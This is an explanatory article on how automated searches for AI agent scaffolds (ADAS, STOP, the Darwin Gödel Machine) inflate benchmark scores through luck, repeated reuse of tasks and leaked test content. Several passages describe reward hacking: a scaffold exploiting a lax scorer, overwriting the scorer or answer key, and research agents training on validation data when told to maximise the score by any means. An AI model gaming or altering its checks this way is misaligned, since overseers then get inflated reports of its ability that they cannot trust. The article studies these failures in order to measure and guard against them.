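# Overfitting to a fixed benchmark scorer in automated searches for agent designs

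## What does a search for agent designs optimise, and where does the scorer sit?

A current AI agent consists of a language model, which turns text into text, and ordinary program code around it, called the scaffold. Many engineers now call it a harness. The scaffold determines what goes into each prompt, which tools the model can call (a file editor, a code interpreter, a web search), what the system stores between calls and when it stops. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that improve themselves, sorts the field by which part changes. Some methods update the model's parameters, while others change only the scaffold, which the survey describes as typically faster and easier to undo.

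An automated design search tries to improve an agent by changing its scaffold, the code around the model. A program, itself driven by a language model, writes a new scaffold, runs it on a set of tasks, records the score and uses that record when it writes the next one. The model inside the agent is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change, so any gain has to come from the scaffold. The score is the search's only measure of ability, and it can rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. Researchers usually keep the function that computes the score outside the code that the search may change. Is that separation enough to stop the search from raising the score without making the agent more capable?

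### The terms, in a small example

Suppose a team wants an agent that solves school arithmetic problems. Its first scaffold sends each problem to the model once and returns the reply. A second scaffold asks the model five times and returns the most common answer. Both use the same model, but the second will probably get more problems right. To find out, the team needs a benchmark, which is a set of tasks plus a scorer. The scorer is the function that turns an agent's output on a task into a number. Here it returns 1 if the agent's final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

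The team has 200 problems and gives 100 of them to the search. These form the search set, the tasks whose scores influence which designs the search keeps or proposes. The other 100 form the held-out set, whose scores must not influence the search or the choice of the final design. If the team runs ten finalists on the held-out problems and publishes the one that scores best, it is in effect still searching. The team wants to know a design's true performance, which is its expected score over the whole distribution from which the 200 problems came. This can't be observed directly, so the team uses the held-out score to estimate it.

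Suppose the first scaffold solves 50 of the search problems and the final one solves 62, while on the held-out problems they solve 51 and 57. The improvement is 12 points on the search set and 6 on the held-out set, and the 6-point difference between these improvements is the optimism gap. The search did find a better scaffold in this case, but only half of the gain on the search set carried over to the held-out problems.

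A promotion is the decision to accept a new design as the current system or as a parent of later ones. A promotion is false if the new design's true performance is no better than that of the design it replaces. Adaptive reuse means testing new designs on tasks whose earlier results shaped those designs. Transfer is how well a discovered design performs on tasks, benchmarks or language models that the search did not use, for instance if the team moved its arithmetic agent to geometry problems or to another company's model.

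### Three search loops

The field takes its name from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS) by Hu, Lu and Clune (2024). They treat agent design as an optimisation problem with three components: a search space of designs the system can express, an algorithm that explores the space, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Some earlier methods varied only the wording of prompts, so their search space excluded agents with different workflows. Hu and colleagues searched over Python code, in which one can in principle write any scaffold.

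Meta Agent Search uses a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles model queries and prompt formatting. The framework leaves one function, named "forward", to be filled in. This function takes in the information about a task and returns an answer, and every design is one version of it. One version printed in the paper prompts the model for a step-by-step solution, passes the solution to a second model call that acts as critic, and feeds the criticism back for up to five rounds, stopping early if the critic marks the answer as correct.

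1. An archive starts out with designs made by people, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The meta agent, the program that writes new scaffolds, receives the archive in its prompt. It describes a new idea and implements it as a "forward" function, then goes over its own proposal twice to check for novelty and for mistakes.
3. The system runs the new function on a set of validation questions, which serve as the search set, and computes a score such as accuracy. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the meta agent, which gets up to five attempts at a repair.
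4. The design enters the archive together with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, and 30 rounds in each of four other domains. Step 4 does not reject weak designs. The score affects the search one round later, when the meta agent sees which earlier designs did well and is prompted to maximise the metric.

The meta agent gets back only a score for each design and the error messages. It sees one sample task in the description of the domain, but no record of which questions a design got wrong. Hu and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a score leaves out most of what a log of the run would reveal, and they propose log analysis as future work. For overfitting, the missing detail looks more like a partial safeguard, since the meta agent can hardly tailor a prompt to a question it has never read. The search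 sets were small, however, with 20 validation puzzles for ARC, 32 questions for GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and 128 for each of the other three domains. The corresponding test sets held 60, 166 and 800 questions.

The meta agent in Meta Agent Search never changes. A year earlier, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a system that also rewrites the program that makes the improvements. This program, the improver I, takes a scorer u (a "utility" in the paper), an existing solution s written in source code, and a language model L. It returns a new solution I(u, s, L) that ideally scores higher. The first improver asks the model for several candidate improvements, scores them and returns the best.

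An improver is also a piece of source code, so it can take the place of s. All that is missing is a scorer for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues judge an improver by how well it improves other programs. They take n tasks, each a pair (u, s), run the improver on every one and average the results:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

This average is the measured meta-utility. The true objective is the expectation of the same quantity over the whole distribution of tasks:

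ū(I) = E[u(I(u, s, L))]

The search can compute û and would ideally maximise ū, which is the distinction between the search-set score and true performance in compact form. An appendix to the paper gives conditions under which maximising the first nearly maximises the second. The recursion itself takes one line:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The previous improver receives its own source code as the solution to work on and û as the scorer. It queries the model and returns a program that becomes the next improver. No separate test compares the successor with its predecessor, so a run can get worse from one round to the next. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the model's replies and to the fact that a program that gets better at improving other code does not necessarily get better at improving itself.

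The theory assumes that the n tasks are independent draws from the distribution. In the main experiment the researchers used a single task, learning parity with noise, in which a program must predict the labels of bitstrings after training on examples, some of which are mislabelled. The sample consisted of five identical copies of this task, to allow for randomness in the model, and each copy scored a program on 20 problem instances. û therefore averaged over random variation in the model's replies and over instances of one problem, but not over different kinds of task. The researchers then ran a test on 50 fresh instances.

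The improver can call the scorer as a function, within a budget, and it also receives a text description of the scorer that includes the essential parts of its source code. The description shows the model how scores are computed but leaves out the individual tasks. The researchers first wrote the budget limits into the prompt of the seed improver, which is code that the search may rewrite, and later improvers dropped them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scorer.

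The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) merged the two roles, so that the agent that solves the benchmark tasks also edits the scaffold. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the DGM uses benchmark results instead. It starts from one coding agent with two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Zhang and colleagues ran it separately on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

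Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code, the agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, and one at 20% with no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the better agent is some ten times as likely to become a parent. After nine working children its weight has fallen to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. High scores attract offspring, and the second factor spreads the attempts around.

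A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one improvement in the form of a GitHub issue. The parent implements the proposal in its own codebase to produce a child. The system scores the child in stages to save money, though a full run of the search on SWE-bench still cost about $22,000. It first tests the child on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code at all, then on fifty more to get a rough score. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on another 140. Every child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score, and the next of 80 rounds begins.

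The diagnosis step gives o1 much more than a score. For SWE-bench, the prompt contains the issue text, the agent's failed patch, the private tests that the benchmark uses to check that issue, and their results. The content of the private tests therefore enters the process that designs the next agent, although the prompt asks for an improvement that is not specific to any one issue or repository, and the agent that makes the edit receives only o1's proposal.

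| System | Open to rewriting | Fixed | What scores a design | What flows back to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search (ADAS) | The "forward" function: prompts, workflow, use of tools | The language models, the meta agent and its prompts, the framework, the scorer | Accuracy or a similar measure on 20 to 128 validation questions | Code and score of every earlier design; error messages |
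| STOP | The improver's source code, including its prompts | The language model, the tasks, the scorers | Average utility û over the sampled tasks | Results of calls to the scorer, within a budget; a description of it without the individual tasks |
| DGM (on SWE-bench) | The agent's codebase, including its tools and workflow | The language models, the choice of parents, the archive rules, the benchmark | Share of tasks solved, out of 10, 60 or 200 | A proposal by o1, which has read a failed run, the private tests and their results |

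All three systems hold the scorer fixed, but they differ in how much information reaches the designer. The ethics statement in the DGM paper includes "evaluation harnesses" alongside the codebase in the scope of self-improvement, but the printed algorithm gives the agent no way to edit the benchmark, and the safety section mentions only the codebase. STOP ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral in 2023, and ADAS used GPT-4 as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 inside the agents in 2024. Newer models have surpassed all of these, so the absolute scores in the two papers are mostly of historical interest, but the loops do not depend on the model.

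### Goodhart's law

The worry about optimising a score is much older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

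Goodhart's law describes an outcome but not how it comes about. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can produce it. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. If M equals G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a positive error, so their G is on average lower than their M. The paper *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. In a design search, the top scorer among many scaffolds is probably both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it affects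 every inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Selecting for extreme values leads into the range where the relationship no longer holds.

Selection alone can produce both of these. The causal variant requires somebody to intervene in the system in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the metric without teaching anybody anything. In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own goals breaks the link. The usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led people to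 breed cobras.

A design search selects designs by their scores, so the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can occur without anything resembling cheating. But the meta agent is also instructed to raise the score, which puts it in roughly the same position as the cobra hunters, who were paid for dead snakes however they got them.

### Three ways to gain points without ability

Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme explains why a measure fails. To judge what a fixed external scorer can do, it is more useful to ask whether the score rose because the search fitted the particular tasks, exploited a flaw in the scorer, or gained control of the scorer itself. The arithmetic agent can again serve as an example.

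Suppose several of the 100 search problems happen to be about trains, and the search finds a prompt with detailed advice on train problems. Or suppose it tries 80 equally good scaffolds and keeps the one that had a lucky run. In both cases the scorer works correctly and every point stands for a right answer, but the search has fitted the particular tasks, so the gain is specific to those 100. Testing on fresh problems from the same source reveals this, because the improvement shrinks and an optimism gap appears.

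Now suppose the scorer only checks whether the correct number occurs anywhere in the output, without isolating the agent's final answer. A scaffold that prints every whole number from 0 to 10,000 will get nearly full marks without solving any problems. This is scorer exploitation, which means raising the score through a flaw in how the scorer measures, without doing the task better or editing the scorer. A held-out set gives no protection, because the same scorer marks the held-out problems and the trick works equally well on them, so the optimism gap is zero. Even true performance goes up, because it is defined as the expected score over all tasks under that same scorer. To notice the problem, the team needs a different scorer or a person who reads the outputs.

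The remaining possibility is that the scaffold alters the scorer. If it runs with write access to the scoring code, it can replace the comparison with a line that always returns 1, or overwrite the answer key. Some cases of exploitation come close to this. An agent that finds the answer key on disk and copies from it has exploited a flaw in the set-up, but it has not altered the scorer because it changed nothing.

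Keeping a fixed scorer outside the editable code guards only against alteration, by removing write access. It does not change how often the search reuses the same tasks, how much of their content reaches the designer (including private tests, in the DGM's case) or whether the scorer accepts outputs it should reject. Fixing the scorer may even make exploitation worse, because a flaw present in the first round is still there in the eightieth. Under a rule such as the DGM's, which favours high-scoring designs as parents, a design that happens to exploit the flaw will tend to have more descendants, each of which starts from code that already contains the exploit.

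## How can repeated testing on the same tasks inflate a score?

Even if a scorer marks every answer correctly, the search can finish with a score that overstates its best design. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources of error: the search picks the best of several candidates, repeats this over many rounds, and builds later candidates on the results of earlier tests on the same tasks (adaptive reuse). Using a fresh batch of tasks in every round would remove adaptive reuse, but the search would still pick lucky winners round after round.

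### The luckiest of eighty designs

Take a search roughly the size of a DGM run, with 80 designs and 50 tasks, in which no idea works. Every design truly solves 20% of tasks, exactly like the one the search started from. On average a design will solve 10 of the 50, but chance moves that number around. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057

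or 5.7 points. The best of 80 independent draws lies on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest design should score near 34%, with 17 tasks solved. The search log shows an improvement of 14 points. If the team runs the winner on 50 new tasks, it should expect 20% again, so the whole 14 points is optimism gap.

Scoring the same 80 designs on a different batch of 50 tasks would not have prevented this, because another design would have won, also with about 34%. Using more tasks does help, but slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. The luckiest design would score a little over 40% with 20 tasks, about 27% with 200, and about 21% with 10,000.

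In a real search some designs are better than others, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. Statisticians call the overstatement the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt the standard theory to loops that keep a change if it scores better. In the simplest version of their model, true performance varies between designs with standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. The share of the winner's lead over the average design that is real is then

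s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 3 points and e = 5.7 points, this comes to 22%. The winner of 80 designs would lead the average design by about 15.5 points on the search set, and its true lead would be 3.4 points. The search would have found a better-than-average design, but the score would overstate its lead by a factor of between four and five.

Staged testing like the DGM's removes only part of this inflation. Consider a design that truly solves 35% of tasks. It must solve more than 40% of the first 60 tasks to qualify for the other 140, and it will do so by luck about one time in six. When it does, it will have solved on average five or six more tasks than its true rate predicts. The next 140 tasks are a fair test, but the score out of 200 still includes the lucky 60, which makes it nearly 3 points too high on average.

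### Why real luck is smaller

The weak point of these calculations is that they assume independence. All designs in a search use the same language model and face the same tasks. Some tasks are so easy that every scaffold solves them, and others are too hard for the model with any scaffold. Suppose that every design solves 5 of the 50 tasks, no design solves another 35, and each design has an even chance on the remaining 10. The average is still 20%, but luck affects only ten tasks. The standard deviation falls to 3.2 points, and the luckiest of 80 designs scores about 27% instead of 34%. If the batch happens to be easy, the starting design benefits as much as its successors, so the easiness does not show up as an improvement.

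Hu and Tang measured how much of the noise candidates share. In their experiments, small Qwen models rewrite their own instruction. Each round produces four candidate rewrites of the current instruction, and in some runs Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions to estimate its true effect. Only 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the candidate. Candidates in the same round shared the rest because they were all compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. At the disagreement rates Hu and Tang found, the difference in score between a candidate and the current instruction would have a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 6 points on 50 questions. For two independent designs with 20% accuracy, it would be 8 points.

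Luck can add almost nothing to the top score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They then froze each run's shortlist of prompts and scored it on a separate pool of questions. Their reference value was the expected score of a rule that chooses from the shortlist partly at random. The top score exceeded it by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method, but not all of that gap is luck, because the best prompt on a list is better than a random mixture. As an estimate of how the rule "deploy the winner" performs on fresh data, the winner's score had an average error of only 0.22 points. Because the separate pool played no part in the tuning, this figure measures the error from picking the best prompt on a finished shortlist,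 not the effect of adaptive reuse.

### Testing over many rounds

A search that requires each new design to pass a statistical test before promotion still makes mistakes, because it tests so often. A test at the usual 5% level promotes a design that is no better than its predecessor one time in twenty. Even with fresh tasks in every round, a search that runs through 80 rounds of useless proposals will make about four false promotions, and has a 98% chance of making at least one.

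Many loops have no such test and keep whatever scores higher. This does more harm when more of the proposals are bad, and most of them were in Hu and Tang's runs. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and the task, and the average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

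Suppose each proposal is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The proposal will still score higher about one time in six. In those cases it looks 2.6 points better on average, but promoting it makes the system 5 points worse. Hu and Tang show that, if the proposals stay equally harmful, the system keeps getting worse even though every promotion shows a measured gain. They derive this for a loop that draws new tasks in every round, so the decline can occur without reusing tasks.

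False promotions can be frequent even when the final score is nearly accurate. Sun and colleagues let a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one set of examples. One of the rules they compared always promoted the change with the largest measured gain. Under this rule, with 2,000 examples, 75 of roughly 390 promotions over 30 runs were false, although the optimism gap at the end was only 0.43 points against a true gain of 7. With 10,000 examples, the gap shrank to 0.15 points, but 71 of about 426 promotions were still false. Most of these false promotions presumably made almost no difference either way. They did little harm to accuracy, but when nearly one in five promotions is false, the list of promotions is an unreliable record of which changes helped.

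### Adaptive reuse

The errors described so far can occur even if the search learns nothing about the tasks. Adaptive reuse, which means using earlier scores to build new candidates, does require such learning. An artificial example with 50 yes/no questions shows how much more it can inflate a score. The example uses 80 arbitrary rules, such as answering "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters, and each rule is right half the time in the long run. The best-scoring rule will get about 67% of the 50 questions right. If we reverse the answers of every rule that scored below half and then let all 80 vote, the vote will get about 84% of these questions right but only 50% of new ones.

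The vote beats the luckiest rule by 17 points because it combines a little luck from every test. No rule contains any knowledge of the answers, and the builder saw only scores. If the team had tested each rule on its own fresh batch of questions, the rules would have been lucky on different questions, and the vote would have done no better than a coin flip on the next batch. Fresh tasks prevent luck from accumulating, though the luckiest single rule would still get 67% on the batch where it won.

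A meta agent reads which designs scored well and reuses their ideas. This is a looser version of the same procedure, since a meta agent is unlikely to combine designs so mechanically. Standard statistical tests cannot correct for it because they assume that the candidate does not depend on the test data. Under adaptive reuse, the candidate depends partly on earlier results from the same data.

Recursion strengthens the effect because a child agent inherits its parent's code. Part of a lucky score comes from randomness in the model's replies, which varies afresh when the system runs the child. The rest comes from features of the code that happen to suit these particular tasks, such as the detailed advice on train problems in the arithmetic example. The child inherits those features, and they raise its score too as long as the tasks stay the same. Luck also affects which agents become parents.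 Under the DGM's selection rule, an agent that truly solves 20% of tasks but scored 34% is about 3.5 times as likely to become a parent as an equally able agent that scored 20% and has as many children.

Hu and Tang measured how far luck builds up in practice. They defined inflation as the current instruction's score on the reused search set minus its held-out accuracy, relative to the same difference for the starting instruction. Inflation rose over the first rounds. In rounds 11 to 20 it averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

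The same data suggest that an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in limits the inflation. An incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat because a challenger has to exceed that score on the same questions. With 16 questions, promotions over an incumbent that had itself won on the set overstated the gain by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 points in their model for fresh questions. Lock-in may also keep out a challenger that is really better, but Hu and Tang did not establish how much harm this does. In the one setting where they redrew the questions in every round, with only three runs, the final result did not improve. Lock-in is probably weaker in the DGM, because its archive has no incumbent that a new agent must beat.

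### Logs carry more than scores

How much a search can learn about its tasks depends on the feedback it receives. A score out of 50 has 51 possible values, so it carries less than 6 bits, and eighty such scores carry at most about 450 bits. A log of a failed run, with the text of the task, the attempted solution and the tests it failed, runs to thousands of characters and can contain far more than that about a single task.

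STOP describes the scorer to the improver without listing the tasks. One reason, according to Zelikman and colleagues, is that a search given the tasks explicitly could overfit to them more easily, especially if the program it writes is large. In the DGM, task content reaches the agent that edits the code through o1's proposal. The proposal is a few hundred words long, so it carries much less information than a full log but far more than a 6-bit score.

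### What a short description guarantees

Information theory can put a limit on all this, however cleverly the search uses its feedback. Start with a single design chosen before anyone has looked at the tasks. If every task yields a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits the probability that the design's score on n tasks exceeds its true performance by more than ε to

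e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose that the search can only ever return designs describable in b bits, in a code fixed before the tasks were drawn. There are at most 2^b such designs. The probability that at least one of them exceeds the limit is at most 2^b times the probability for one. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

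for every design of b bits at once. The gap here is the score on the search set minus true performance. Since the bound covers all the designs the search could have returned, it doesn't matter how the search arrived at one of them, and adaptive reuse is included. With δ = 0.05, it takes these values:

| Length of the description | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (one design fixed in advance) | 17 points | 9 points | 1.2 points |
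| 10 bits (about a thousand designs) | 32 points | 16 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 bits | 85 points | 43 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 bits | no guarantee | no guarantee | 19 points |

With 50 tasks, the guarantee becomes meaningless at about 140 bits, because the bound reaches 100 points, the largest gap possible. That is less than 18 characters of plain text at 8 bits each, while an agent's code runs to thousands of characters. Even choosing from only a thousand designs allows a gap of 32 points. With 10,000 tasks, the score of a 100-bit design can overstate its performance by at most 6 points.

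The bound is loose, but the voting example shows that very little information can produce a large gap with 50 tasks. The vote depends on the 50 questions only through 80 bits, one for each rule, recording whether that rule scored below half. The bound for 80 bits is 76 points with 50 questions and 5.4 points with 10,000. The vote's actual gap is 34 points with 50 questions and would be about 3 points with 10,000.

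The theory in STOP's appendix is a bound of this type. Zelikman and colleagues consider all improver programs of at most l characters from an alphabet of size |Σ|, and n tasks drawn independently from the distribution. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured meta-utility û and the true one ū differ by less than

ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for all these programs simultaneously. It follows that the program with the highest û has a ū within 2ε of the best possible. Its true value is at most ε below its measured value, its measured value is at least that of the truly best program, and the measured value of the truly best program is at most ε below its true value. In this sense, optimising û nearly optimises ū whenever ε is small.

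But ε is small only if the number of tasks is large compared with the length of the program. For a program of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols, ε = 0.1 would require about 460,000 independent tasks. STOP's main experiment used far fewer, with five copies of one task. The appendix also mentions a way to avoid reusing tasks. If every call to the scorer draws a new task at random, n independent tasks are enough for any search that makes at most n calls, whatever the length of its programs. Other methods let a search reuse its tasks and correct for the reuse by limiting feedback or requiring stronger evidence.

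### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Researchers have tuned their systems on the same public benchmarks for years, but the worst case that this theory allows has mostly failed to appear. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019 that support this. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image-classification benchmarks, by following the original procedures. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, which suggests that adaptive reuse was not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants can see their rank on a public leaderboard throughout, while a separate test set decides the final ranking.

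One explanation is that the models people submit are very similar to each other, so there are far fewer distinct candidates than the number of tests suggests. Bertran and colleagues suspect another reason, which is that successful strategies can be described briefly. A strategy may emerge from hundreds of experiments, but an expert can often write it down as a list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. If they are right, b is small and the bound is tight enough to be useful.

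They tested this with research agents built on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent trained models on eight datasets, making up to several hundred attempts and receiving a score on a reused validation set after each one. A second agent then compressed the explorer's best strategy into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A fresh "reproducer" agent got this note and the training data but no access to the validation set. If the explorer's success had depended on chance features of the validation set, the reproducer should have done worse than the explorer.

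At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record, the reproducer given the 32-token note came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it. Reproducers given an empty note only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the improvement came from the notes. The explorer's scores on the validation set and on a held-out set also stayed close on all eight datasets.

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues cut the explorer's feedback to one bit, indicating whether its new model had beaten the previous best. On held-out data, the explorer did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. The researchers think this suggests that the useful part of the feedback is coarse, because the explorer chooses among strategies that differ a lot.

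In a third experiment, they gave explorers the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score by any means and, for some datasets, shrank the validation set. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 recorded checkpoints their validation result was more than 10% better than their held-out result. Reproducers given a 128-token note failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

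These experiments are good evidence that adaptive search on a large benchmark does little harm as long as the search has access only to scores. They also show that this changes quickly when it has access to the examples. A design search falls between these two cases because it cannot train its frozen model on the tasks but can write hints about them into a prompt or a tool.

### Does the reply hold for 20 to 60 tasks?

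The validation sets in the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, apart from a text dataset of 5 million tokens. Meta Agent Search used as few as 20 tasks, and the DGM scored most of its agents on at most 60. The compression argument still depends on the number of examples, so it gives a looser bound for smaller sets. For the experiment with one-bit feedback, with 50 attempts and at most seven records, Bertran and colleagues' basic bound on the gap with 5,000 examples is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh. With 50 examples, it would be 24 and 47 points.

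The argument that useful feedback is coarse has the same problem. One bit of feedback is enough to guide a search if good strategies beat bad ones by more than the noise. A gain of two or three points is easy to detect on 5,000 examples, but on 50 tasks it is usually hidden by an error of several points, and the bit is then close to random. A design search may well find a few improvements early on that are large enough to detect even on 50 tasks. After that, most real improvements can't be distinguished from luck on small sets.

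Hu and Tang tested small reused sets directly, and their results are consistent with this. In the pre-registered part of their study, which covered four combinations of model and task, the score on the search set after 20 rounds exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In one combination, which asked a small model to sort bank customers' queries by intent, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points with no measurable gain in held-out accuracy, which changed by −0.6 points, give or take 0.7.

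A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved a great deal when it started from a one-sentence instruction, and nearly all of the gain came in the first round. Hu and Tang then restarted it from an instruction that was already good. In the four planned runs, the reported gains with 16 questions were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on the bank queries, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question classification and did not change on the bank queries. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8. A search that starts from a good design is therefore the most prone to inflated scores, because few real improvements are left and just as many candidates can score well by luck.

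The researchers found the same problem outside their purpose-built loops when they ran GEPA, an established program that evolves prompts by reflecting on failures and reuses one validation set throughout. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's internal scores implied gains of 38.8 points on question classification, 18.8 on the bank queries and 6.2 on school maths problems, but the held-out changes were 19.2, 1.2 and −0.9 points. With 256 validation questions, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. The comparison concerns only GEPA's internal scores, since its developers report their published results on separate test sets.

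A search with an inflated score can still be useful. GEPA's real gain on question classification was about as large with 16 questions as with 256, partly because testing on the smaller set used less of the budget and allowed ten times as much search. Hu and Tang's own loops found better instructions for question classification when they had more questions to test on, but the size of the set made no detectable difference for the maths problems. The evidence from large benchmarks therefore applies to small sets only in a weaker form. A search on a few dozen tasks can find a better design, but its score is a bad guide to how much better the design is, and sometimes to whether it is better at all.

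The inflation is harder to estimate for agent code. Hu and Tang tested short instructions on questions with clear answers, not agents or programming tasks. Agent runs are more random, which would increase the winner's curse according to their model if everything else stayed the same. But luck affects fewer results on a benchmark where most tasks are either trivial or hopeless for the underlying model. Their reused set of 64 questions, for which the inflation was about 7 points, is the closest in size to the DGM's 60 tasks, but they used a different kind of search.

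## Do designs found by ADAS and STOP work on unseen questions, tasks and models?

ADAS and STOP both reported that their designs worked on tasks the search had not used. In ADAS, Hu and colleagues found that agents from Meta Agent Search beat hand-made agents on test questions, on other benchmarks and with other language models. In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues found that an improver developed on one problem also worked on five others. The scores are now out of date, but the comparisons between designs still indicate how much of a gain carries over when the tasks or the model change.

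### What the ARC test puzzles were held out from

For the ARC experiment, Hu and colleagues used puzzles with grids of at most 5×5 cells from the easy public training set. They ran each design five times on the 20 validation and 60 test puzzles to average out the randomness in GPT-3.5's replies. After 25 rounds, the best discovered design was correct in 13.7% of its test attempts (41 of 300). The best of five hand-made designs, which samples five chain-of-thought answers and combines them, was correct in 8.0% (24 of 300).

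The meta agent received only validation scores, so the test results could not influence how it wrote new designs. But Hu and colleagues scored every discovered design on the 60 test puzzles, and the three they later moved to other models were those with the highest test accuracy, so they used the test puzzles to choose the winners.

By a rough estimate, luck in this choice could explain about half of the lead, but not all of it. If all 25 designs had a true success rate of 8%, the score of the best hand-made design, and each had 300 independent runs, the luckiest would score about 11% and the next two a little over 10%. The actual top three scored 13.7, 13.3 and 12.7%. The hand-made design's 8.0% is also the highest of five scores on the same puzzles.

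The winner's printed margin of error, ±3.9 points, is what 300 independent runs would give. But the five attempts at each puzzle are not independent, since a design that fails a puzzle once will often fail it again. If all five attempts at a puzzle always had the same result, the margin would be nearly ±9 points. Part of this uncertainty cancels when two designs are tested on the same puzzles, so the comparison between them is more reliable than their individual scores.

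The winner's printed code also makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle: five first attempts, then a round of "human-like" feedback and comments from three expert roles on each attempt, three rounds of refinement, and a final decision. The hand-made runner-up samples only five answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from making more attempts and not from how the design arranges them.

Before each refinement, the code also splits all the feedback into words, removes the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. A comment describes this as avoiding redundancy, but the model receives a jumble of words instead of sentences. Hu and colleagues credit the design's complex feedback mechanism with refining answers more effectively. A high score can't confirm that explanation, because it measures the whole program, including any parts that have no effect or make the answers worse.

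### Two large gains and two small ones

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search in each of the other four domains, using the benchmarks DROP (reading comprehension, scored from 0 to 100 by how much the given answer overlaps with the correct one), MGSM (school maths in several languages), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA. The appendix on these experiments gives the sizes of the validation and test sets and the number of runs, but no rule for choosing which of the 30 designs to report. If the researchers chose by test score, as they did for the ARC transfer, the reported test scores are somewhat too high, whereas choosing by validation score would not have inflated them.

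If all 30 designs were equally good, picking the one with the best test score would still raise the score by an estimated 1 point on DROP and 3.5 points on each of the other three benchmarks.

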